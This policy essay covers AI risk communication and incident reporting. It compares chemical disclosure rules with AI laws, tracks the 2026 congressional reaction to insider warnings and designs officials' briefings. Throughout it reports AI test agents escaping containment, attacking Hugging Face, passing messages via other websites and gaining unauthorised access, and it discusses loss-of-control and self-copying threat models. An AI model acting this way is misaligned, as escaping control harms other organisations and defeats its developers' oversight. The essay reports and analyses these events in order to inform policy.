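A different US law covers accidents. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act require plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to write plans for preventing and responding to a release. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Role in Emergency Planning and Notification at Chemical Facilities* notes that each plan must assess a worst case as well as alternative scenarios meant to be more likely. For a toxic gas, the EPA requires the plant to assume that its largest vessel empties in ten minutes, in weather that disperses the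 gas slowly. The plant then estimates how far the gas would spread and how many people live within that distance, but it does not have to estimate how likely such a release is.

A fire chief can use a worst-case scenario without a probability to decide which schools and hospitals need an evacuation plan, since a school well outside the affected area doesn't need one however likely the accident is. But the chief can't use it to decide which plant to inspect first. Suppose a release at one plant could reach 100,000 people and has a one in a million chance in any year, while a release at another could reach 2,000 people and has a one in 1,000 chance. On average, the first plant would expose 0.1 people a year and the second would expose two. Ranking the plants by worst case would put the first on top, even though the expected harm from the second is 20 times as great.

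An official might still prioritize the first plant, because a town may never recover from such an accident, but they need the probabilities to see what they would give up by doing so. Similarly, an AI developer that reports "this model could contribute to mass casualties" gives officials a reason to plan but no way to rank the model against other dangers.

Publishing worst-case scenarios can also raise security concerns. The U.S. Congress feared that the scenarios would help terrorists choose targets, and its *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) restricted public access to them, initially for a year, while the government assessed the danger and wrote longer-term rules. The later rules let people read the scenarios and take notes in federal reading rooms, but not make copies. The restrictions also covered the alternative scenarios, so the public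 lost easy access to the more useful half of the information. Supporters quoted in the Congressional Record nonetheless expected local citizens to keep learning about nearby risks.

The same problem arises with AI. A full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would warn officials, but it would also teach attackers the method. A government could publish that a model failed the test and how serious the failure was, and share the method only with officials who have security clearance.

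### Proposition 65

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires companies to warn people before exposing them to harmful amounts of any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The warnings are now on so many products and buildings that they don't distinguish "between wolves and puppies", according to a 2016 Harvard paper quoted in The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025).

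The law requires a warning for a carcinogen only if lifetime exposure would cause more than one extra cancer case per 100,000 people, but the label doesn't show how far a product exceeds that threshold. NRDC estimated Alar's risk at about 24 times the threshold, yet Alar would have carried much the same warning as a product just above it. A company that doesn't know its customers' exposure can also post a warning to be safe, because an unnecessary warning costs less than a test or a lawsuit.

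Critics say that people therefore ignore the labels, though until recently there was little research on whether the law works. Steptoe, a law firm that advises businesses, complains instead that the warnings mislead consumers into thinking the products cause cancer. Both complaints may be true of different shoppers. The state has since made the labels a little more informative. Even the short version must now name at least one chemical, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* from OEHHA, the agency that runs the scheme.

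The better evidence for Proposition 65 is about companies. For a study published in 2025, Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues interviewed 32 large manufacturers and retailers and found that they often replaced a listed ingredient to avoid having to give a warning, partly because they feared being sued. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* summarises the work, which the institute's scientists carried out. Many of the manufacturers also changed the products they sold in other states, according to The Spokesman-Review. The findings rely on companies' favourable accounts of their own conduct, and a replacement isn't necessarily safer than what it replaced. Still, they suggest that an undiscriminating warning can change what companies do even if readers learn almost nothing from it.

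Officials who have to decide which risks deserve a law can't use warnings like that. They need regular reports that measure the same things each time and separate serious risks from trivial ones. Reports that don't separate them would probably produce the alarm fatigue that critics of Proposition 65 describe.

### Reporting AI incidents

Governments have begun to require something similar of AI developers, although most of the laws are very new.

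| Where | Status in December 2026 | Other duties that could inform officials |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Confidential summaries of risk assessments on models used inside the company |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar summaries every three months |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Independent safety audits |
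| European Union (AI Act) | Reporting duty since August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of the gravest risks |

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York will give them 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (New York State Senate). The EU's reporting duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, and its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, must show that they comply in some other way, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

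The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the definition's four categories require somebody to have been hurt, although one of those three also accepts enormous financial damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

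The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 was the first big test of this definition. At a hearing on 10 August, a California emergency official said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. SB 53 didn't cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. Legislators learned about the July attack because OpenAI chose to publish an account and let in outside investigators, who agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

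California requires too much disclosure about chemicals and too little about AI. Under Proposition 65, a trace of a chemical can lead to a warning, while under SB 53 a company does not have to report that its AI system broke out of a test and attacked another business. SB 53's high threshold spares officials from trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, the incidents they could learn most from before anyone dies.

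Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a field such as biology, or exposes a security failure. They would keep the fastest deadlines for emergencies and let companies group many other events into periodic reports. This seems right to me because it avoids having to choose one threshold for everything. A state could require a call within a day about a system that has escaped and is still uncontained, and a quarterly table of minor escapes from test environments.

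California may soon change its law. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These are proposals, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

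#### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

Factories can weigh the chemicals they release, but nobody has an equivalent unit for a loss of control, and a simple count of incidents could mislead. Suppose a developer reports three escapes in one quarter and 12 in the next. If it ran 50,000 tests in the first quarter and 40,000 in the second, the rate rose fivefold, from 0.6 to 3 per 10,000 tests. But if it ran 200,000 tests in the second, the rate stayed the same. Even a higher rate might mean only that the developer had got better at noticing escapes. California's basic form records the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, so an official couldn't work out a rate from it.

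The chemical inventory also includes factories where nothing went wrong. If an incident-reporting system receives no reports for a year, it may be because nothing happened, nobody noticed or companies didn't report what they knew. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The regular risk summaries are more like the inventory, but officials will struggle to compare them if each company describes its assessment in its own way.

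Public pressure is weaker too. Journalists can look up any factory in the inventory, but CalMatters (2025) reports that California's incident reports are closed to public records requests. The state shares them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, and will start publishing a summary in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, and officials are the readers who matter most here. But sending reports to one state agency does little if the danger is national. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

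The biggest difference is that past reports predict future risk better for chemicals than for AI. A factory that makes the same product by the same process will probably release about as much of a chemical next year as it did this year. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so a year of reassuring reports covers weaker systems than the ones officials will have to worry about next.

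## The September 2026 warnings in Washington

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), a group of 19 House Democrats, wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for immediate public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They complained that Anthropic had taken months to notice three such attacks, and warned that the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine". Congress was in recess until 14 September, and members received a much blunter warning before they returned.

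### From Coxon's post to the recess

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had quit. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two current Anthropic researchers agreed. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years.

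Coxon's sentence was a claim about what insiders believe, and these replies supported it. It didn't explain how AI would kill anyone, but Coxon did in interviews, where he said he most feared AI being used to make itself more intelligent. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) quotes him on what such systems might do, including "hacking critical infrastructure, building extinction-level bioweapons". An official who saw only the post would have learned that people at Anthropic were frightened, but not what to ask them.

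Within three days, Solender reported, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Amodei worried that in six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one behind July's attack on Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet. This is one of the month's easiest warnings to check, because by September 2027 people will know a good deal about what such swarms can do.

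On 14 September, the day Congress returned, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Bernie Sanders had already arranged a private one for 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers for the hour-long session as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. No AI company was due to speak. Afterwards, Tegmark said that concern was breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He has campaigned for years to raise that concern, so his impression is weak evidence of what the senators thought.

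By 18 September the House had passed a bill about data centres' electricity costs and left to campaign for the midterm elections. Most House members were away from Washington on 23 September, when a congressional hearing examined whether the United States and China could reach a binding, verifiable agreement on catastrophic AI risks.

The warning changed as people repeated it. Coxon had given a date but no probability. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at roughly 10%, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Reporters soon merged the two, and The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) attributes the words "within a decade" to Coxon. The time frame matters because a 10% risk spread evenly over four years is about 2.6% a year, while over ten years it is about 1%. Johnson then defended the president by saying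 that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", which rebutted a prediction of certain death that neither researcher had made. Hubinger would probably agree with Johnson's statement, since a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival.

### Officials who engaged with the danger

Written questions are better evidence of what a politician understands than a remark in a Capitol corridor. At the end of September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports that he asked whether they were building systems that could improve themselves, whether they tested models on computers cut off from the internet, whether they could disable a system that had escaped control, and whether they would admit independent inspectors.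 These questions show that at least one person in Khanna's office understood how control might fail and what might prevent it.

More than a dozen Republicans told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risk seriously. John Kennedy of Louisiana described "the Terminator risk" that AI could become like an independent species that doesn't share human values and no longer works for people. This shows partial understanding. The label comes from a film, but the description is a fair summary of loss of control and doesn't depend on the machine being conscious or evil. Thom Tillis of North Carolina said "It's not a hoax" and told doubters to look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen. He pointed to the right evidence but didn't say what he thought it showed. Others, such as Ralph Norman of South Carolina, only rejected the word "hoax", which shows concern but not understanding.

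The president's party usually follows him, and this break suggests that AI had not yet become a partisan issue in the way climate change has. But the dozen or so Republicans who broke with him were about one in 20 of the more than 260 in Congress.

Some of the alarmed members showed less understanding than their alarm suggested. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, compared AI regulation with cutting the national debt and called regulation "so straightforward" because even the industry wanted it. But experts disagree about which rules would work, and companies that want regulation may not want the same rules. A legislator who expects an easy fix may lose interest after learning that there isn't one.

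### Dismissal and suspicion

Trump's response is the clearest case of dismissal. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI, and that the people calling for limits had also warned about climate change. The day before, he had blamed "very negative forces", according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). None of these reasons bears on whether developers can control their models. The worry about China is a serious argument against slowing down, but the danger could be real even if slowing down would help China.

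Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that on 21 September Trump added that the same people had predicted doom before. This may be a convenient argument rather than a sign of alarm fatigue, since nothing here suggests that he was ever more receptive to such warnings.

Johnson's position is harder to classify. He called fears of extinction overstated, which could be a considered view, and said companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. That overlooks why the companies were asking for help. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and Altman had said he needed the government for international coordination. Emil Michael, at the Pentagon, dismissed the alarm as fear of change and relied on competition to contain the harms, which won't persuade people who think competition is part of the problem.

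The senior committee Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine "their credibility". This is a reasonable rule of thumb, because most extreme predictions fail, but someone who relies on it alone will reject a true warning of extinction as readily as a false one. Although the lawmaker dismissed Coxon's warning, they still thought Congress needed a better grasp of AI.

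#### Suspicion of a commercial motive

Several Republican senators thought the companies were after money. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Cruz of Texas accuses "giant companies" of asking for regulation that would lock in their dominance and keep out competitors. Rick Scott of Florida says businesses often asked him for rules for the same reason when he was governor. Ted Budd of North Carolina wonders whether AI companies are creating demand for their own security products.

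Questioning a source's motives is part of weighing evidence, and is only dismissal if the questioner stops there. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, didn't stop there, since he was helping to draft a bill on catastrophic AI risks that same month. He could consistently believe that the danger deserved a law and that large companies would try to write that law. Budd wanted companies to put their engineering effort into safety. Scott came closest to dismissal, saying that nobody with a family should build something that would kill them. This implies that AI developers can't really believe their own warnings. But some may keep building because they think others will do so anyway, and Coxon had stopped and given up his shares.

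Trump used the companies' interests to make the opposite argument, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Asking for rules suggests sincerity if the rules would ruin the companies, but self-interest if, as Cruz argues, they would protect the biggest ones. A briefer can help by asking which rule the official has in mind. A licence that only a rich company can afford would fit Cruz's theory, while a limit on how fast the leading companies may advance would hurt those companies most.

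Some on the left were suspicious too. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) call the reaction "mass panic" and argue that the government could use existing laws. They suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a slowdown because both companies were spending money so fast, and that an agreement among the leading firms to slow down would amount to a cartel. That danger is real, and any such agreement would have to guard against it. But the attack on Hugging Face had already happened, whether or not the companies had a financial motive for slowing down.

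### Whether the bills were an overreaction

By late September, members of Congress were promoting at least five approaches. The details below come from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and, for the ban, Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

| Main sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
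| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control |
| Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Thune (R) and Klobuchar (D), with Cruz | Unpublished in mid-September |
| Sanders (I) and Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of AI |

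Whether the ban is an overreaction depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is about 0.1%, as the sceptical forecasters estimate, permanently giving up everything superintelligence might achieve is probably too great a sacrifice. If the chance is 10% within a decade, as Hubinger estimates, the sacrifice looks modest. An official could accept Hubinger's estimate and still oppose the bill, because an American ban would not bind Chinese laboratories. Making the ban permanent is harder to defend on either estimate, since researchers might one day show that they can control superintelligent systems.

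The same test applies to doing nothing. Johnson warned that emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race with China, which he called a threat to every American. Holding off on legislation is sensible if he is right about AI's safety, but if he is wrong, relying on companies to police themselves is as disproportionate as a needless ban.

The kill-switch bill is narrower than early coverage suggested. It applies to the most powerful models, so it would not burden developers of harmless ones. The Obernolte–Trahan bill could backfire because it would require more disclosure from developers nationally but suspend state laws. A legislator alarmed by Coxon could vote for it without noticing that the loss of state laws might outweigh the added disclosure. Luna's special session would have taken a few days of Congress's time, which is hard to call excessive if the estimated risk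 of catastrophe is above zero.

Hawley and Blumenthal first introduced their bill in September 2025, a year before Coxon's post. Thune and Klobuchar were building on a bill from the previous Congress. The warning seems to have drawn attention to members' existing proposals more than it prompted new ones.

### What remained by December

None of the House bills was close to becoming law when members left to campaign, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Many Democrats described AI as an issue to take up in 2027 if they won a majority. Senator Ruben Gallego's proposed select committee had wide support, though some members feared it would take work from their own committees. The government's voluntary security review of new models dates from early August, so it was not a response to Coxon. The most concrete plans late in the year came from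 California's governor in November.

Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, called Trump's view of AI "the least popular position in America". This was a politician's impression of public opinion. Only polling with the same question before and after 8 September could show whether the warnings had changed public opinion.

Trump continued to support AI. At the United Nations on 22 September he promised to encourage the technology and said that US documents would call it "super intelligence". A week later he signed an order requiring federal agencies to use that term. According to Stanciuc's *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'* (2026), on 8 October he called people who still said "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY". In November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor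 of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). On 29 November Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) reported that he meant to make the term compulsory.

The new name makes the danger harder to explain. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, and Sanders and Casar's ban depends on that meaning. Their bill sounds like a ban on chatbots to an official who has picked up the White House's usage. Trump's "100 percent" is ambiguous for the same reason, because he may only have meant that he is in favour of AI. Anyone briefing an American official now has to define "superintelligence" before asking for the official's view on it.

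Warnings from inside the companies continued on 24 November, when Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources said that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

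Mills's report is more useful to officials than Coxon's post because it describes what happened in tests as well as what people fear. An official could ask either company which tests its models had failed and who outside the company had seen the results. But the sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many of their colleagues disagree.

### A warning in Qiushi

That same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, also published a warning. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, said that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to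 appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay and Coxon's post raise the same fear, but Coxon spoke for himself, against his former employers. Within a week the president had contradicted him, and members of the president's party had contradicted the president. The essay appeared in Qiushi, which publishes what the Chinese Communist Party is willing to have officials read. It therefore gives some indication of what China's leadership considers acceptable to discuss, but it doesn't commit the government to anything, and the lack of public disagreement doesn't mean that Chinese officials agree. Earlier in November, China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Those measures could reduce the risk without slowing development.

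The essay is relevant to the most common American argument against restraint, which assumes that China would race ahead regardless. In September Khanna had asked US intelligence agencies to assess how well Xi Jinping and the party understood catastrophic AI risks, and the essay in Qiushi provided a small part of the answer. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had ignored Khanna's earlier request that they join American companies in slowing down. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) shows that some in Congress already wanted talks. The essay is a reason to use such talks to find out what China would accept, though it is only weak evidence that China would stop.

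### Why the warning got attention

In their August letter, Casar and his colleagues described real incidents in measured language and asked for hearings. Coxon posted one frightening sentence, and within three days dozens of members were demanding action. A campaigner comparing the two might be tempted to conclude that blunt talk of extinction works better than a careful account of what went wrong.

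The two warnings differed in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of tone. Coxon was an insider who had given up shares to speak, while the letter came from politicians of one party. His post appeared six days before Congress returned and eight weeks before an election, when members had reason to be seen responding and little time to legislate. Johnson made the election part of his case for ignoring the alarm. That same week, six research groups said that OpenAI's escaped agents had used at least ten more websites to pass messages, and Anthropic said it had halted several scientists' efforts that could have led to biological weapons. Nobody can tell how members would have reacted to the same post in March, or to a calmer one from the same man.

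Amodei's essay can't have caused the calls for action that Solender reported on 11 September, because it came out later. The episode also disproves claims such as that elected politicians will never discuss extinction in public or that Republicans will always repeat the president's view. But one episode can't show how often a similar warning would succeed.

Even the Senate briefing offers no fair comparison between senators who attended and those who didn't, because they chose whether to go, and those who went were probably more worried to begin with. If Sanders had offered two sessions a week apart and randomly assigned senators to them, researchers could have questioned both groups between the sessions to find out what the first group had learned from an hour with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra.

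## Designing and testing a briefing

Anyone writing a briefing on catastrophic AI risk has to rely on evidence from other settings: radon leaflets, climate reports, terror alerts and meetings with MPs. That evidence supports eight design principles, some much more strongly than others.

| Principle | Failure it prevents | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from what the audience believes | The official keeps a mistaken belief that makes the advice look pointless | Moderate: trials with the public, not officials | Weeks of interviews |
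| Explain the mechanism before the conclusion | The official dismisses extinction as a film plot, or accepts it only because famous people do | Weak: briefers' experience | A busy official may leave before the conclusion |
| Separate observation, inference and forecast | A guess becomes a fact as people repeat it | Weak: historical cases | The message sounds less urgent |
| Attach numbers to words | "Unlikely" means 1% to one reader and 40% to another | Strong for climate reports, though many still misread them | People repeat the number without its source |
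| Show disagreement and the reasons for it | The official hears the other side from a lobbyist and feels misled | Mixed | Some immediate loss of trust |
| Say what would change the assessment | One missed date discredits the whole warning | Weak: logic, not experiments | The briefer can be proved wrong |
| Offer actions within the official's powers | A frightened official avoids the subject | Strong for health campaigns, untested for officials and AI | Briefers may oversell the action |
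| Keep urgent language for defined triggers | Alarm fatigue | Mixed | A danger may arrive without setting off a trigger |

The advice to explain the mechanism before the severity comes mainly from García Martínez's meetings, and none of the message experiments compared the two orders. A briefer can reduce the disadvantage of this order by naming the subject in the first sentence and delaying only the claim about severity.

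Labelling a forecast as a forecast won't stop people from exaggerating it, but it gives readers something to check the exaggeration against. If the swine flu advisers had written down their private guesses in 1976, the health secretary could have asked why a possible pandemic was now being described as certain.

Gustafson and Rice found that audiences tend to respond badly to disagreement, so experiments give little support for showing it in a briefing. The main reason to show it is honesty.

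Some evidence from outside health campaigns suggests that officials value information they can act on. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes work with one institution on computer simulations for emergency planning. The institution's policymakers cared less about predicting exact movements than about whether a simulation could justify changes they had the power to make in training, staffing, messaging or infrastructure.

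Triggers should be events that people can observe, such as a developer failing to shut down an escaped AI system within a day. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France asked for something similar after rehearsing an AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that without agreed thresholds, participants spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

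### A worked example

Suppose a briefer has a couple of minutes with a backbench British MP. Both invented paragraphs below refer to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which was still a main subject at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

An alarming version:

> "AI is already out of control. In July, OpenAI's AI broke free and attacked another company. Experts say there's a 70% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within three years. We have to act now."

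The 70% is one OpenAI employee's reported estimate. "Broke free" suggests a revolt, and "act now" doesn't tell the MP what to do.

A reassuring version:

> "AI is a tool. It isn't conscious and doesn't want anything. The July incident was a testing error. Most experts don't expect a catastrophe, and if a system ever misbehaved, its developer would just switch it off."

This is harder to correct because it is partly true. Most AI researchers do think a catastrophe is unlikely, but many would not call the chance negligible.

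The revision below repairs both.

| What the briefer says | What it does |
|---|---|
| "I'd like to talk about people losing control of an AI system, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop it." | Names the subject, so the MP doesn't picture a faulty chatbot. |
| "People often say you could just switch it off. With most of today's systems, you could." | Starts from a common belief and grants what is right about it. |
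| "But developers train these systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so a system can end up with a goal nobody intended. It doesn't have to be conscious." | Gives the mechanism, and removes the false comfort about consciousness. |
| "In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems." | Observation, without "broke free" or "testing error". |
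| "That tells us a leading developer can fail to contain its own system. It doesn't tell us that the system was rebelling." | Inference, with its limit. |
| "A far more capable system might copy itself to other machines, so switching off the original wouldn't stop it. In the worst case, people might never get control back." | Forecast, marked by "might". The worst case comes only after the explanation. |
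| "In a 2023 survey, at least half of the AI researchers put the chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly permanent at 5%, one in 20, or lower. A few said 70% or more." | Replaces "experts say" and "most experts" with a dated source. A written note should add that the question covered every route to catastrophe, not just loss of control. |
| "People who worry less often expect gradual progress, with time to fix problems. People who worry more doubt that we'd get a second chance." | Gives reasons the MP can question. |
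| "I'd worry less if outside testers spent a year trying to make these systems escape and failed. I'd worry more if escapes continued after developers had fixed the known faults." | Says what would change the assessment. |
| "You could ask the minister in writing whether a company here would have to report an escape like July's. That won't make any system safer by itself, but it could expose a gap in the law." | Offers something a backbencher can do, without overselling it. |
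| "I'm not telling you this is an emergency today. I'd call you the same day if a system had escaped and its developer couldn't stop it." | Saves urgent language for a defined event. |

The revision takes over two minutes to say, while the alarming version takes about 15 seconds. If the MP has only 30 seconds, the briefer could keep the definition, the July incident and the suggested question, add that experts disagree widely about the danger, and send the rest in writing.

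### Two real briefing documents

The Federation of American Scientists booklet is eight pages long and accompanies a wider report produced with the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI had already published a one-page guide for new members of Congress and their staff, *The Policymaker's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both are meant to help officials understand AI risk, though a single page can't be expected to cover as much as a booklet.

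The booklet handles disagreement well. It describes the hype, "normal technology" and superintelligence camps, and gives officials questions to ask anyone who proposes a policy. One is "What evidence would actually change your mind about a particular risk?" The next is whether that evidence will arrive before the chance to act has passed. An official could ask a campaigner or a lobbyist both questions.

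The booklet is weaker on loss of control. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim write that systems vastly more capable than humans "may not be controllable", but don't explain how a system could come to act against its developers' intentions. They also don't say how likely any of the dangers are or how many experts belong to each camp, so an official could finish the booklet believing that the three camps are the same size.

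The booklet recommends a small set of early-warning indicators, such as how long AI systems can work on their own, and says governments should tie them to decision points. This is close to defined triggers, but the booklet gives no thresholds. A usable version might require that once a public model can work unaided for a week, a named department must review its emergency powers within a month. Most of the other recommendations are addressed to "policymakers" in general, so a backbencher can't tell which ones they have the power to act on.

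FLI's guide works best as a glossary. A staffer who meets the phrase "model weights" in a draft bill can look it up in seconds. The guide defines loss of control in one sentence, as something a superintelligent system might do. A reader who thinks superintelligence is hype can therefore skip it, even though weaker systems have already escaped their tests. The guide also lists loss of control alongside six other risks, including deepfakes and job loss, without indicating which are most severe, most likely or most disputed.

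The guide also blurs observation and prediction. It says that researchers used an AI system "to identify 40,000 chemical weapon compounds". This seems to refer to a 2022 experiment in which drug researchers used software to propose 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The molecules included known nerve agents, so the concern has a basis, but the researchers didn't make or test them. They had also deliberately set the software to look for poisons, whereas the guide's definition of chemical and biological risk mentions only accidents.

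The guide is dated 13 January 2025 and describes President Biden's executive order on AI in the present tense. President Trump revoked the order a week later. Any one-page summary of current policy needs a date beside each claim, or someone to take it down when it goes out of date.

Neither document mentions any testing on readers.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people take roles in an invented crisis and decide what to do as a facilitator gives them news. Officials have to use the information they receive, which can expose gaps that a written briefing would not.

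RAND, an American research organisation, built an exercise around loss of control of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first hear that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody knows who did it. A week later in the scenario, they learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, now spreading through computer systems worldwide.

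The players couldn't choose a response until they knew who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation near Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure. Officials may remember this problem better after having to make the choice themselves than after reading about it in a briefing.

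Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Notetakers recorded which questions the players struggled with, and which capabilities and plans they wished they had. The exercise was meant to gather information from the players, not to test what they had learned. RAND's other AI exercises produced similar results. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 people on an AI-designed virus, in which participants' top request was better biological surveillance. Shamir and colleagues ran three sessions on criminals using AI for cyberattacks, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. Participants found specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk more useful than broad warnings.

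An exercise can't show how likely a crisis is, because the crisis is written into the scenario. In a study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people who wrote themselves into a story about a future risk felt it was 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations closer than people who wrote about something unrelated did. Taking part in an exercise about rogue AI agents could well have a similar effect. Facilitators should finish by saying which parts of the scenario have already happened, which are plausible extensions and which they invented.

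Players may also learn only about the danger the organisers chose. In July 2026, members of two House committees played a war game in which China used AI to attack American ports and railways. They had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving troops would deter China or escalate the crisis, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who led the participating members, as saying afterwards that it was time "to gain a decisive American lead in the AI race". McCaul may have thought so already, but a scenario about a hostile state using AI gave members little reason to consider whether the winner of a race could control the AI it had built.

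#### What medical exercises suggest

Medical exercises have produced better, though limited, evidence on learning. Sena, Forde and colleagues (2021), in *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, tested trainee doctors before and after a session that 18 of them attended. Their average knowledge score barely changed, from 63% to 64%, but their confidence in handling a disaster rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. All 13 people who answered the later survey called the exercise effective, but with so few responses, a modest gain in knowledge could have gone undetected. Still, an official who becomes more confident without learning more may be worse off than before.

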